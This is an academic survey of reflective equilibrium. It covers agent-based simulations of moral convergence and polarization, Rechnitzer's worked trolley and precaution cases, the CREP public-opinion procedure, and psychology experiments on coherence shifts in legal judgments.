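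The agents dealt with clashes in different ways. Some mostly moved the center and others mostly changed the tolerance, using their preferred response 90% to 100% of the time. A third type chose among the four responses at random. The starting tolerance ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and the share of cases with an intuition ranged from 2% to 100%. Agents could also share a starting principle, an order of cases, or a ranking of which features to change first.

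When ten agents started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Averaged over the other settings, the best result for these communities was worse than the worst result for communities that shared a starting principle.

Agents who start with the same principle already agree, so reflection can only preserve or destroy that agreement. Agents with more intuitions diverged more, because each clash is another choice they can make differently. Sharing a ranking of features reduced the divergence only slightly. Agents who changed their principle's tolerance diverged less than agents who moved its center, because a fixed center leaves only four nontrivial principles. But after a run of cases that seemed wrong, some of the agents who changed the tolerance tightened it until their principle permitted nothing, not even its own central case.

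Communities did well when the agents shared almost everything: the starting principle, the habits for handling clashes, the ranking of features, the number of intuitions and the order of cases. Even then, agreement was not guaranteed. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried patterning the intuitions so that a case could seem permissible only if it had a certain feature. This helped when agents had intuitions about at most about a tenth of the cases, and made no visible difference when they had more.

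Kelly and McGrath considered the idea that people who apply reflective equilibrium perfectly might converge if they started from justified judgments. The model's result counts against this idea, because agents with the same principle, intuitions and order of cases can still reach different conclusions.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter's suggestion that real communities would do even worse is less certain. They chose their simplifications to make it easy for each agent to reach equilibrium, and infer that a more realistic model would make agreement harder. But a simplification can help each agent reach equilibrium while making agreement between agents less likely. The ban on reconsidering verdicts does this, because it makes the effects of an early accident permanent. The agents also have no reason to prefer one principle to another, whereas in the 2021 model a preference for simple theories seems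 to cause much of the rise in agreement. Requiring identical principles is also a strict test of agreement, though a looser test would not have changed the results much, since the agents' final principles were mostly not close to identical.

### Following precedent

Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspected that agents would do better if they talked to each other. Courts, for example, keep rulings consistent with earlier decisions, and teachers who present a thought experiment often tell students which answer most philosophers accept.

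*Precedent and rest stop convergence in reflective equilibrium* models one stretch of the process of reaching reflective equilibrium, in which agents start with identical lists of commitments and look for a rule that captures them. If all the agents find the same rule, the paper calls this "rest stop convergence", because reflection may continue afterward. Agents with no information about each other converge only if nothing in their deliberation is left to chance, an implausible condition.

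The paper then lets agents share their verdicts over a network as soft precedents, which an agent considers but need not follow. These precedents matter most when an agent's intuition and principle conflict. In the volunteer case, an agent could look at what its neighbors had decided. Brun and colleagues report that groups were more likely to converge on one principle when the network was denser, meaning that more of the agents were in contact.

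People can therefore reach agreement without having nearly everything in common beforehand. For a moral realist, though, agreement reached this way is weak evidence that the shared principle is true, because the agents influence each other's judgments. If the first few had judged differently, the group might have settled on another principle. This matters less for a legal system, because it needs shared and predictable rules even where several would be acceptable.

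### Rawls's overlapping consensus

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls accepted that citizens of a free society will always hold different comprehensive doctrines, such as religions or general moral theories. He hoped they could still share a political conception of justice, a set of principles for the basic institutions of society, with each citizen accepting it for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. He called this an overlapping consensus. Rawls didn't try to show that one would form, and he assumed that every doctrine would have to support the shared conception.

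In *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, Lohse (2024) treats that assumption as a hypothesis and tests it with a version of the 2021 model that starts from an empty theory and changes one sentence at a time. With Lohse's 17 sentences, this version compares 34 sets of commitments per step, whereas the original would compare about 129 million. Lohse uses only arguments with one premise, because earlier tests by S. Flick had found that the simpler search does about as well as the original when every argument is of that kind.

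The 17 sentences are four comprehensive doctrines, 12 everyday moral verdicts and one political conception. Each doctrine implies a given verdict, contradicts it or has no link to it, with equal probability. Citizens start with random views on the verdicts and no view on the doctrines or the political conception. Lohse tried all 70 combinations of links between the four doctrines and the political conception, with 1,000 runs for each. The realistic combinations include these:

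| How the doctrines relate to the political conception | Runs in which the citizen accepts it |
|---|---|
| All four imply it | 74.5% |
| Two imply it and two contradict it | 37.6% |
| Two imply it and two are neutral | 32.7% |
| All four are neutral | 0% |
| All four contradict it | 0% |

Even when every doctrine implied the conception, about a quarter of citizens did not accept it, partly because many citizens never adopted a doctrine. Across all the combinations, 37% of runs ended with a theory made up only of everyday verdicts. When the doctrines merely imply the conception, such a theory gives no reason to accept the conception.

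Acceptance of the political conception was even higher with another kind of link, where rejecting a doctrine commits a citizen to the conception. When at least three of the doctrines have this link, acceptance is close to 100%. Citizens usually end up rejecting more doctrines than they accept, so the link often applies. But Lohse could not think of a real doctrine and political conception related in this way.

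Lohse concludes that the results fit Rawls's assumption, and finds this worrying because the assumption is demanding. However, the assumption could not easily have failed this test. The model's citizens start with no political convictions, and no everyday verdict bears directly on the political conception, so only a doctrine can lead them to it, and they cannot reach it if all four doctrines are neutral. Real citizens, whatever their religion, have views about free speech or fair trials that a political conception could account for. Lohse proposes adding such verdicts next, along with rival political conceptions, and describes the present figures as a benchmark for those later models. The figures are also rates for individual citizens, whereas a consensus requires most of a society to accept the same conception. Lohse did not check whether the societies with high rates still had a variety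 of doctrines.

### Debates that bring people together

Lohse's simulated citizens share a fixed list of arguments and never speak to each other. *Debate Dynamics* (Betz 2012) instead simulates debates in which arguments arrive one at a time. Each participant holds a position in a dialectical structure. If a new argument makes that position inconsistent, the participant moves to the consistent position that changes their view on the fewest sentences.

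Arguments can be random, or the speaker can choose them with an opponent in mind. There are four strategies:

| Strategy | Premises come from | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fortify | The speaker's position | Something the speaker believes |
| Attack | The speaker's position | The negation of something the opponent believes |
| Convert | The opponent's position | Something the speaker believes |
| Undercut | The opponent's position | The negation of something the opponent believes |

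The choice of argument matters because an undercutting argument always forces opponents to revise their position, while an attack from premises they reject never does.

Betz found that controversy tends to increase agreement and to bring participants closer to the truth. If a debate continues until only one consistent position remains, everyone must hold it. That position is the true one if all the arguments are valid, because valid arguments never rule out the true position.

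Before that point, a valid argument can take someone further from the truth. Suppose a person accepts *Most lives*, *Don't push* and *Forced choice*, and then hears the footbridge argument, which shows that the three can't all be true. They give up one of them at random. The effect depends on how many of the three were false:

| False beliefs among the three | Average change in the number of false beliefs |
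|---|---|
| 1 | +1/3 |
| 2 | −1/3 |
| 3 | −1 |

If only one of a person's three beliefs is false, they are more likely to give up a true belief and end up with two false ones. But at least one of the three sentences can be false in seven ways, and if all seven are equally likely, the number of false beliefs falls by an average of 1/7. The argument helps because it applies only to people who are certainly wrong about something.

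The benefit depends on the arguments being valid. An argument with a missing premise, like the parity argument about the trolley cases, may rule out the true position, and further debate will not bring it back.

### Debates that split a group

DebateLab@KIT distinguishes disagreement from polarization. People can disagree on scattered points without forming factions. A group is polarized when it has split into clusters whose members largely agree with each other but strongly disagree with members of other clusters.

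A single valid argument can split a unanimous group. Suppose 12 people all accept *Most lives*, *Switch*, *Don't push* and *Forced choice*. After the footbridge argument, each must give up one of the three sentences that conflict. If four people give up each one, the group splits into three camps. Members of the same camp agree about everything, and members of different camps disagree about two of the four sentences. This happens even though nobody is biased or forgetful and everyone makes the smallest change that removes the conflict.

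Kopecky's *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents* (2022) found in simulations built on Betz's theory that exchanging arguments can polarize a population without any social influence, and that speakers' strategies affect how far it polarizes. Most earlier models needed a further assumption. Kopecky's project page, *Polarisation dynamics in agent-based debate models*, lists limited memory and communication biased by trust as examples, and notes that populations in those models did not polarize without such factors. In Banisch and Olbrich's *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment* (2021), agents prefer to talk to others with similar attitudes, so different groups come to believe different sets of facts. Kopecky's *Argumentation-induced rational issue polarisation* (2024) drops these assumptions, and the population still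 polarizes even though its agents remember everything and respond rationally to every argument.

This result is compatible with that of Betz, whose agents follow much the same rules, even though the two seem to contradict each other. Average agreement can rise while a group splits. Suppose ten people start with random views on 20 sentences, so that each pair disagrees about 10 sentences on average. A debate then sorts them into two camps of five. Members of the same camp agree about everything, and members of different camps disagree about 16 sentences. Averaged over all pairs, disagreement has fallen from 10 sentences to 8.9. The same debate therefore counts as convergence if we measure average disagreement and as polarization if we look for clusters.

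Agreement is guaranteed only when a debate has gone on long enough that almost no freedom is left, and few real debates about ethics get that far. People also keep raising new questions, and each new sentence with no arguments attached doubles the number of consistent positions. If people add new sentences quickly enough, the debate may never become dense. Kopecky's project includes simulations that add new sentences during the debate.

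In all these debates, people revise their views whenever consistency requires it. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) model debaters who want the truth but incur a penalty for changing their minds. Each then has a reason to let the others explore different views, and strategies that suit the individual leave the group worse off. The penalty resembles faithfulness in the 2021 model, except that it also affects what other people learn.

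In Betz's *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics* (2022), language models debate in English instead of using numbered sentences. As in the older models, agents that only read contributions become polarized if they favor congenial arguments or like-minded peers. When agents also write contributions, how they write affects the outcome more than which arguments or peers they favor.

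### Leaving out disputed judgments

Precedent and debate both change people's views during reflection. Tersman (2024), in *Seeking a reflective equilibrium in the face of disagreement*, describes a test that applies earlier and excludes judgments that a person's peers reject from the starting set of considered judgments. He uses the test to answer the objection that reflective equilibrium leads competent people to incompatible equilibria. The argument relies on conciliationism, the view that people who discover that an equally competent and well-informed person disagrees with them should give that person's judgment serious weight, perhaps as much as their own. People who apply the test start from sets that conflict less, and are less likely to reach radically different equilibria.

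Some philosophers reject conciliationism and hold that people may stand by their judgment when a peer disagrees. Brun and colleagues report Tersman's reply that this is plausible only in situations unlike those in which people try to justify their moral views.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations offer some support for Tersman's conclusion, since agents with a shared starting principle agreed more when they had fewer intuitions. The 2021 model offers less support. In Beisbart and colleagues' seven-sentence example, s₁ implies s₃, s₄, s₅ and the negation of s₆, while s₂ implies s₅, s₆, s₇ and the negation of s₄. Suppose one person starts with s₃, s₄ and s₅, and another with s₅, s₆ and s₇. Neither denies anything the other believes, so Tersman's test removes nothing. With the 2021 weights, the first person adopts s₁ and the second adopts s₂, and they end up contradicting each other about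 four sentences.

If they compare their results and apply the test again, the first person must remove s₄ from their initial commitments and the second must remove s₆. The first starts again from s₃ and s₅ and ends with only one of them, chosen at random. The second ends with only s₅ or only s₇, also chosen at random. They no longer contradict each other, but each has lost a conviction that nobody disputed.

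Both people have better views available than these thin ones. The global optimum is still s₁ for the first person and s₂ for the second, each together with everything it implies. So for a consequentialist about justification, removing the disputed judgments does not resolve the original disagreement.

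## Applying the method to real moral questions

The simulations start with a fixed set of sentences and arguments, but a person with a real moral question has to find many of them while reflecting. Tanja Rechnitzer has worked through two such questions by hand, one about trolley cases and one about precaution, and recorded the revisions step by step.

### How Thomson changed her mind about the switch

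Judith Jarvis Thomson once held that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five workmen onto one, but in "Turning the Trolley" (2008) she argued that the bystander must not. Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, reconstructs her argument as eight revisions that alternate between the commitments and the theory. The 2021 model alternates in the same way, but Rechnitzer weighs the considerations by judgment instead of computing a score.

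The reconstruction starts with five commitments:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
- The driver of a runaway trolley must steer it away from five workmen and towards one.
- A bystander at a switch may divert the trolley in the same way.
- A bystander on a footbridge must not push a man into its path.
- Duties not to interfere with people (negative duties) outweigh duties to help them (positive duties).

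The initial theory has two principles. *No killing* requires letting five people die rather than killing someone to save them, which explains the verdicts on the judge and the footbridge. The other principle forbids killing five people if it is possible to kill only one instead, which explains the verdict on the driver. *No killing* contradicts the verdict on the switch.

In Freivogel's four-sentence extract from this case, the program gives up that verdict the first time it revises the commitments. Rechnitzer's rules don't allow this yet, because a reasoner may override an independently credible commitment only if other considerations outweigh it, and a wish for consistency is not enough. The bystander at the switch might resemble the driver more than the person on the footbridge, in which case *No killing* is too broad. The rules would also allow Thomson to drop *No killing*, as she had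 in 1985, but by 2008 she found the earlier solutions unsatisfactory.

Thomson considers more cases, including one in which the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. She judges that he must not kill the workman to avoid sacrificing himself, just as someone who wants to give to Oxfam must not steal the money to avoid giving their own. She also holds that nobody is morally required to die to save five others.

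Thomson then returns to the original bystander, who can't sacrifice himself. If he wouldn't have done so even if he could, she thinks he has no right to sacrifice someone else. If he would have, she has no immediate answer. But if nobody has to die to save five others, the workman doesn't have to agree to die either, and Thomson concludes that even an altruist must not force that sacrifice on him. In either case the bystander may not divert the trolley, so she reverses her original verdict.

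Rechnitzer cites the delay as evidence that the method puts real constraints on a reasoner. The method rules out a quick fix, but it doesn't force the reversal. Someone who is very confident about the switch could reason in the opposite direction and conclude that an altruist may divert the trolley. Rechnitzer avoids this by stipulating that the intuitions about the different cases are about equally strong, much as the 2021 model gives every commitment the same weight.

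In a last step, which is not in Thomson's article, Rechnitzer adopts the priority of negative duties as a principle, which reduces the number of principles from ten to three. The theory becomes simpler but less precise, because someone first has to decide which duties are negative. The final position is consistent, but Rechnitzer concludes that it is not in equilibrium. It relies on disputed distinctions, such as the one between killing and letting die, and nobody has compared it with rival positions. It also faces Frances Kamm's objection that we may sometimes draft soldiers even if we would not volunteer ourselves.

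### Building a precautionary principle

Rechnitzer knew where the trolley reconstruction would end because Thomson's article already existed. In the book *Applying Reflective Equilibrium*, also published in 2022, Rechnitzer tries the method on a question without a predetermined answer: when does morality require precautions against harms that may never happen?

The study starts with 31 commitments, each with a low, medium or high weight. Two are well-known statements of the precautionary principle, which get a low weight because they are vague and contested. One, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Another 29 commitments emerge during the process.

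After testing these statements and several other proposals as theories, Rechnitzer adopts a maximin principle, which tells people to choose the option with the best worst case when the alternatives risk something that no gain could outweigh. The principle doesn't specify which harms are that bad, so Rechnitzer adds that violations of rights take priority over other harms. The theory's score for how well it accounts for the commitments rises from 126.5 to 143.5.

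Two new commitments then count against maximin. A theory should specify which possibilities are too remote to matter, such as a snake escaping from a zoo and entering a house through the ventilator. It should also use evidence about how plausible an outcome is, even if nobody can assign it a reliable probability. Rechnitzer therefore switches to a rights-based version of a rival, the Tripartite Precautionary Approach. It requires precautions to be proportionate, which means that they must not create a threat that the same rule would require people to prevent, and that people should choose the cheapest precaution that meets this condition. The new theory scores 152.5, compared with 144 for the rights-based maximin principle.

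A case about asbestos partly explains the difference. After 15 years of large-scale production, reports link the dust to lung disease, but nobody has studied it systematically. Rechnitzer's commitment is to start research and regulate asbestos strictly without banning it yet. Maximin ranks regulation and a ban equally, since both avoid the worst outcome. The tripartite approach selects regulation because it costs less.

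Rechnitzer also rewrites commitments to fit the theory:

- **Vaccines.** One commitment says that the alleged link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism is no reason to refuse vaccination. Rechnitzer first interprets this as a denial that the threat is plausible. After the change of theory, Rechnitzer goes back to the original wording and interprets it as the claim that refusing the vaccine would be a disproportionate precaution.
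- **Job offers.** Someone can take a dull, badly paid job in New York or a much better one in Chicago, which requires a flight with a tiny risk of a fatal crash. The commitment that they should choose Chicago becomes the weaker claim that the theory should not tell them to choose New York. Rechnitzer argues that the project concerns risks to other people, so the theory doesn't have to cover risks people take for themselves.
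- **The environment.** The claim that environmental threats take priority becomes the claim that they do so insofar as they threaten rights. Its weight rises from low to high, because the theory now supplies a reason for it.

The vaccine revision makes a vague sentence clearer. The other two are more open to criticism. The new theory could not explain the job example, and narrowing the subject removed the problem. In the environmental case, the theory helped give the commitment more weight, so the extra weight is not independent evidence for the theory.

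### Where judgment replaces calculation

Rechnitzer assesses both final positions against much the same six conditions:

| Condition | Trolley cases | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and commitments agree | Yes, given disputed distinctions | No conflicts, but two commitments remain unexplained |
| Changes respect the earlier commitments | Yes | Yes |
| Some commitments are credible on their own | Yes, if Thomson's intuitions are not too controversial | Yes, though the weights are rough |
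| The theory has virtues such as simplicity | Yes, but its main principle is vague | Yes |
| Background theories support the position | Not examined | Not examined in depth |
| The position is at least as plausible as its rivals | Not examined | Not examined in detail |
| **Verdict** | No equilibrium | Approximate, preliminary equilibrium |

The two assessments are similar, but their verdicts differ. The precautionary study did compare several theories along the way, which may justify some of the difference. But the conditions don't specify how much comparison is enough, so Rechnitzer has to decide.

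Background theories also matter in ways that random structures leave out. In the trolley case, the principles yield verdicts only when combined with assumptions about what counts as killing or as a good deed. The precautionary principle needs a theory of which rights people have, and Rechnitzer stipulates that a suitable one exists. A different theory of rights could change what the principle recommends.

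The pool of sentences also grows in Thomson's case, from seven to 25, and the new sentences cause the reversal, whereas the 2021 model keeps its pool fixed. That model also has difficulty when a reasoner rewrites a sentence. It would treat the weaker claim about the job offers as a new sentence and penalize the loss of the old one as if the reasoner had abandoned it.

Rechnitzer accepts that the precautionary study would probably have taken a different path if the later commitments had been explicit from the start, but doesn't see this as a problem because the final position must respect all the commitments, whenever they were added. Several final positions may still meet that requirement. Neither study tests how many do, since nobody else worked independently from the same starting list.

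### The computing cost

*Summary* uses the trolley reconstruction to show why the original model can't handle realistic cases. With 25 sentences, each step means comparing 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, sets of commitments, which would take 14 minutes on a computer that scored a billion sets per second. The precautionary study has over a hundred elements, including cases and background information. Just the 60 commitments that Rechnitzer held independently of the theory allow about 4 × 10²⁸ sets, which would take the same computer more than a trillion years.

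If the theory is fixed, a program doesn't have to list every set, because the score depends only on the total penalties for account and faithfulness. The program can go through the sentences one at a time and track which totals are possible, which takes fewer than a million operations for 25 sentences. Finding the best theory is harder, because what a theory implies depends on how its principles combine.

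A program that changes one sentence at a time has only 50 options at each step, but it can get stuck. Rechnitzer's simplification of the trolley theory, for example, adds one principle and removes seven, and the program will not get past the first of these changes if it lowers the score. Allowing up to eight changes at once raises the number of options to about 350 million. Someone also has to write out the sentences and arguments beforehand, though software may be able to do part of this work.

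### Starting from public opinion

Rechnitzer suggests that reasoners should let others challenge their positions, because one person can easily overlook an important case. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose a procedure that starts from the public's judgments and is meant to produce policies that are ethically defensible and politically legitimate.

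CREP filters public opinion in two stages. Researchers first try to remove unreliable answers. They check whether the order or wording of the questions affects the results, whether participants understood the issue and had time to think, and whether the sample represents the population. They can also use people's behavior to correct their stated views. For example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of those who receive the diagnosis do so.

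Policymakers and experts then compare the remaining judgments with the main ethical theories. They discard a judgment that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this with the Moral Machine study, which collected about 40 million responses on whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and with separate research on disability:

| Public preference | Kantian view | Utilitarian view | Contractualist view |
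|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | No, on a strict reading | Yes | Yes |
| Save women over men | No | No | No |
| Save the young over the old | No | Yes | Probably, if the age gap is large |
| Save non-disabled over disabled people | No | Depends on the effect on well-being | Perhaps, if the disability is very severe |

They keep the preference for saving more people, reject the one for saving women, and leave age and disability for further research and debate.

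In this procedure, theories can override public judgments but are not revised in response to them. At most, policymakers can give more weight to theories that match public opinion. CREP is therefore closer to a test of public opinion than to mutual adjustment, and its results depend heavily on which theories are included.

Some philosophers object to using such data at all. John Harris called the Moral Machine work "useless", and Peter Singer has argued that ethics should set aside particular moral judgments altogether. Savulescu and colleagues reply that ethical theories disagree and themselves rely on intuitions, usually those of a few philosophers. Using such data could also let majorities impose their prejudices on minorities, which the comparison with ethical theories is meant to prevent.

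A different objection to the filter comes from *Reflective equilibrium is enough*, which argues against screening judgments before reflection begins. Disability illustrates the problem. Savulescu and colleagues note that people who regard disability as a mere difference would see the preference for saving non-disabled people as prejudice, perhaps to be removed at the first stage. Whether to remove it is much the same moral question that the procedure is supposed to help answer. They also concede that they have no recipe for cases where some theories support a widespread judgment and others reject it, which are often the cases where policymakers most need help.

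### The Singapore programmes

The National University of Singapore now runs large research programmes based on this approach. CREST-SG (Collective Reflective Equilibrium for Science Translation – Singapore) covers healthy longevity, precision medicine, pandemics and artificial intelligence, and a legal team works across all four. According to Bauer (2026), in *Job*, Julian Savulescu and Sumytra Menon lead the programme, which in June was recruiting a researcher to run surveys and combine the results with ethical analysis.

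A related programme on genetics has funding of $3,869,983 from November 2024 to October 2029, according to NUS's *CREPSING* project page. One question is whether police should have access to a national collection of genetic data. According to NUS's public summary, *CREPSING* (2024), police used data from Singapore's TraceTogether app in a murder investigation in 2020 without telling the public beforehand. After a public backlash, the government restricted such use to very serious crimes. The researchers plan to survey Singaporeans about their concerns before recommending a policy on genetic data.

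According to the project page, policies should be ethically justified in terms of Singaporean values. Savulescu and colleagues preferred to test public judgments against theories that moral philosophers take seriously, because principles chosen only for their popularity could let harmful views through. If the Singapore researchers rely mainly on local values, their policies may win more public support, but the second filter will be less likely to catch a prejudice most of the public shares.

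## Experiments on how people adjust judgments and principles

Rechnitzer deliberately revised commitments and principles and recorded each step. Psychologists have instead studied how people handle hard cases when nobody has told them to look for an equilibrium. Many people adjust their views until they fit together, often within an hour and apparently without noticing. The main evidence is the coherence shift, a measured change in how people assess the evidence or arguments that brings those assessments into line with the decision they are reaching.

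### The Quest case

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles to judge an invented libel case. Jack Smith, an investor in a software company called Quest, posts a gloomy message about the company on an online bulletin board. The share price collapses and Quest goes bankrupt. It later emerges that Quest had been secretly developing a product that might have saved it, and the company sues Smith. The two sides disagree about six points:

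- **Truth:** whether the message was well-founded.
- **Cause:** whether the message or bad management ruined the company.
- **Motive:** whether Smith wanted revenge or wanted to protect other investors.
- **Regulation:** whether Smith broke a company rule about notifying the management first.
- **Speech:** whether society should regulate speech on the internet.
- **Analogy:** whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

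Before hearing about Quest, the students rated the same six points separately, in short passages about other people and companies or about general policy. They then spent a few minutes on an unrelated puzzle, read the case, gave a verdict and rated the points again. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings to a scale from −5 (favoring Smith) to 5 (favoring Quest).

The case was finely balanced. Of the 48 students in the main analysis of the first experiment, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Even so, 75% of them chose one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale of confidence that they had reached the best verdict.

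| Experiment | Groups compared | Average rating before the case | Average rating after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (48 students) | Decided for Quest; decided for Smith | 0.37; −0.20 | 1.42; −1.56 |
| 2 (19 students, one week between ratings) | Decided for Quest; decided for Smith | −0.34; −0.30 | 0.94; −1.03 |

In the first experiment, the gap between the two groups grew from about 0.6 points to 3. Of the 21 pairs formed by the six points and the verdict, only two had a significant positive correlation before the case, but 20 did afterward, so a student who favored Quest on one point tended to favor it on the rest. This makes it less likely that the gap grew because each student was won over by one argument and ignored the others.

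The change is clearest in students' ratings of the two analogies. At first, students mildly agreed that the internet resembles a newspaper and that it resembles a telephone system. The two ratings had a weak positive correlation (0.28), which is reasonable because the internet can resemble both. After the verdict, the correlation was −0.65, because students had come to treat the analogies as rivals and reject the one that didn't fit their decision.

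Only one of ten initial questions predicted the students' verdicts. Those who later decided for Quest had been more favorable from the start to regulating the internet by law (1.96, against −1.09 for the others). The same question predicted the verdict again in the third experiment. The second experiment, which was much smaller, showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. Some students may have built their whole view of the case around one existing opinion.

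### Before or after the decision?

People might reach a verdict for one reason and then adjust their other views to defend it. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance predicts such adjustments after a choice. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told some of the students to delay their verdict because another judge's ruling in a related case was about to arrive. While they waited, these students said which side they were leaning towards and rated the six points. The experimenters then said there would be no ruling after all and asked for a verdict.

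Nearly all of the shift had happened by the interim ratings. Holyoak and Simon concluded that growing coherence helps people reach a decision and does not merely justify it afterward. But the students had stated their leaning just before they rated the points, so they may have been defending it. Holyoak and Simon reply that six of the 30 students later switched sides, which suggests that the leanings were not firm decisions. The switches show that some students were still open to changing their minds, but not whether the ratings moved before the leanings formed.

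People also misremember their original judgments. In the second experiment, students returned a week after the verdict and tried to recall their original ratings. Those who had decided for Smith had originally averaged −0.30 but recalled −1.32, which was even further towards Smith than their ratings after the verdict. With so few students, this result was not quite significant. The third experiment, with a delay of about half an hour, showed a clear effect in the same direction. The best single predictor of students' recalled ratings was their ratings after the verdict, not their original ones.

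This matters for any model that includes faithfulness. People who rely on memory will underestimate how much their commitments have changed, because their memory of the earlier ones has shifted towards their present view. Writing the commitments down at the start would avoid the problem.

### Changing one fact

In the third experiment, Holyoak and Simon varied the facts about Smith. Half of the 64 students read that he had a history of constructively criticizing companies he invested in, and the other half read that he had a history of harming and libeling them. The arguments on the six points were the same in both versions.

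Smith's history bears directly on his motive, and the students' views of his motive differed as expected. The history also affected the verdict, with 78% deciding for Quest when it was bad and 28% when it was good. Ratings of the other five points shifted too. The two groups' average ratings were almost the same at first (−0.27 and 0.01), but ended at 0.93 when Smith's history was bad and −0.71 when it was good.

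Simon et al. (2004) describe this as a shift in all the other inferences, including some unrelated to the one the experimenters manipulated. However, when the points were tested separately, the difference was significant for truth, cause and regulation but not for speech or analogy, where a defendant's character is plainly irrelevant. Part of the shift may have been sensible inference, because someone who has libeled companies before is more likely to have posted a baseless message.

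Holyoak and Simon considered a similar explanation, that students simply found a dishonest defendant less credible. They compared statistical models in which Smith's history affected several points directly with a model in which it directly affected only his motive, the motive affected the verdict, and the verdict affected the other points. The second model fitted the data better. However, it is based on correlations in data from 64 people, and most of its causal directions come from the theory.

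The students then judged another case, in which an internet company called Infoscience and its employees disagreed about a bonus. The dispute depended partly on whether the company was more like a newspaper or a telephone company, and partly on whether the employees or a new computer system deserved the credit for its profits. Students who had read about the bad Smith gave different answers about who deserved the credit (0.20, against −0.48 for the others). The chain of influence runs from Smith's character to his motive, the first verdict, the analogy, the same analogy in the new case, the second verdict and the credit. The effect across all six steps was only about 0.04 standard deviations, and the difference in verdicts on the second case was not significant. A change in one moral or factual belief can therefore affect distantly connected ones, but in this experiment most of the effect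 was lost along the chain.

### How a network produces the shift

Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, trace the idea to the consistency theories of mid-century social psychology, which never gave a general account of how attitudes form. Constraint satisfaction networks supplied a mechanism. Holyoak and Simon simulated their third experiment with a variant of Thagard's ECHO, using the same kind of updating as the trolley network.

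The simulation goes through three stages:

1. **Before the case.** Each argument is a unit with a weak link, usually 0.01 or −0.01, to a source that represents prior knowledge. There are almost no links between arguments. After 50 cycles, the activations are all weak, from −0.28 to 0.18, and favor neither side overall. The lowest belongs to the claim that society should regulate internet speech.
2. **The Quest case.** Each argument gains a link of 0.10 to the verdict it supports and a link of −0.10 to its direct rival. The two verdicts suppress each other with a link of −0.20. The small initial dislike of regulation gives the verdict for Smith a slight advantage. That verdict then strengthens the arguments for Smith, which strengthen the verdict further. After another 50 cycles the network has accepted every argument for Smith and rejected every argument for Quest.
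3. **The Infoscience case.** The network keeps the telephone analogy, which now favors one side of the new dispute, and settles on that side.

This feedback depends on symmetric links, like those in Thagard's networks. The updating is also partly random, so another run of the same network can end with the opposite verdict and every argument reversed.

Holyoak and Simon present their network only as proof that such a mechanism can produce the pattern. They chose the links themselves and did not try to match the size of the students' shifts. Their weights also make a large shift likely, because an argument's link to the verdict is about ten times as strong as its link to prior knowledge. Stronger links to prior knowledge would make the arguments shift less. Experiments therefore have to measure how much people resist such shifts, since the network does not predict it.

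Researchers have since found coherence shifts in other tasks, such as choosing between job offers. *A Third View of the Black Box* (Simon, 2004) applied the research to trials. Legal scholars had long argued about whether judges reason from facts and law to a verdict or choose the verdict first. Simon argued that many decisions fit neither description, because a person's view of the facts and premises shapes the conclusion while the emerging conclusion reshapes that view. As a result, whichever decision the person makes seems better supported than it is. *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) extends the idea to biased reasoning in general.

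### Taking sides in court

An assigned role can start a coherence shift even when it carries no information about the case. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, gave students in Bonn the evidence against an employee accused of stealing from the company safe. They randomly assigned each student to be an intern with the prosecution or the defense, and gave them 20 minutes to outline an argument for their side. After their work as advocates was over, the students had to predict how a real court had ruled on the same evidence. In the first two experiments, they could earn money for a correct prediction.

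| Incentive to be accurate | Students | Prosecution side predicting conviction | Defense side predicting conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 for a correct prediction | 149 | 64% | 50% |
| €100 for a correct prediction, paid in one case out of ten | 92 | 56% | 40% |
| A realistic prediction helps their own side in a plea bargain | 29 | 46% | 37% |

The bias was about as large with the €100 prize as with the €5 one, although students took much longer to decide. In the plea bargain, where an exaggerated offer would hurt the side making it, the prosecution's offers were still far more severe than the defense's. The statistical evidence for the predictions is weaker than the consistent pattern suggests. The first result was significant only on a one-sided test, and the second narrowly missed significance even on that test until Engel and Glöckner excluded seven students whose own verdict differed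 from their prediction.

Students had also rated the main pieces of evidence beforehand, in unrelated stories. For example, they judged how far to trust a bystander who was 95% sure of having seen a particular person bring flowers for a colleague. When they rated the evidence again at the end, they mostly downgraded what hurt their side. On a scale from −500 to 500, students on the prosecution side rated evidence of innocence 125 points lower than before and barely changed their ratings of evidence of guilt. Students on the defense side rated evidence of guilt 55 points lower and evidence of innocence 16 points lower.

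These shifts statistically accounted for the effect of the role on the predictions, but differences in which evidence students looked up did not. However, the students rated the evidence again only after making their predictions, so the shifts may have produced the predictions, as Engel and Glöckner think, or the students may have adjusted their ratings to match their predictions.

### Attempts to reduce the shift

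Asking people to be fair does little to stop them from favoring the side they are assigned. Engel and Glöckner describe an experiment in which Simon and colleagues told participants to investigate a cheating case for either a university or a student, and to be fair and objective. Their judgments still favored the side they worked for. In *Extension*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned law students to argue one side of a legal dispute in class. Within 40 minutes, their predictions favored that side. This bias was not reduced by reminding them that a prediction requires a more neutral view than advocacy.

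In research on settlement negotiations, Linda Babcock and colleagues found in 1995 that self-serving bias depends on people knowing their role when they read the case. Once people have formed a view of the case, they tend to interpret further evidence to fit it, so preventing a shift in judgment may be easier than undoing one.

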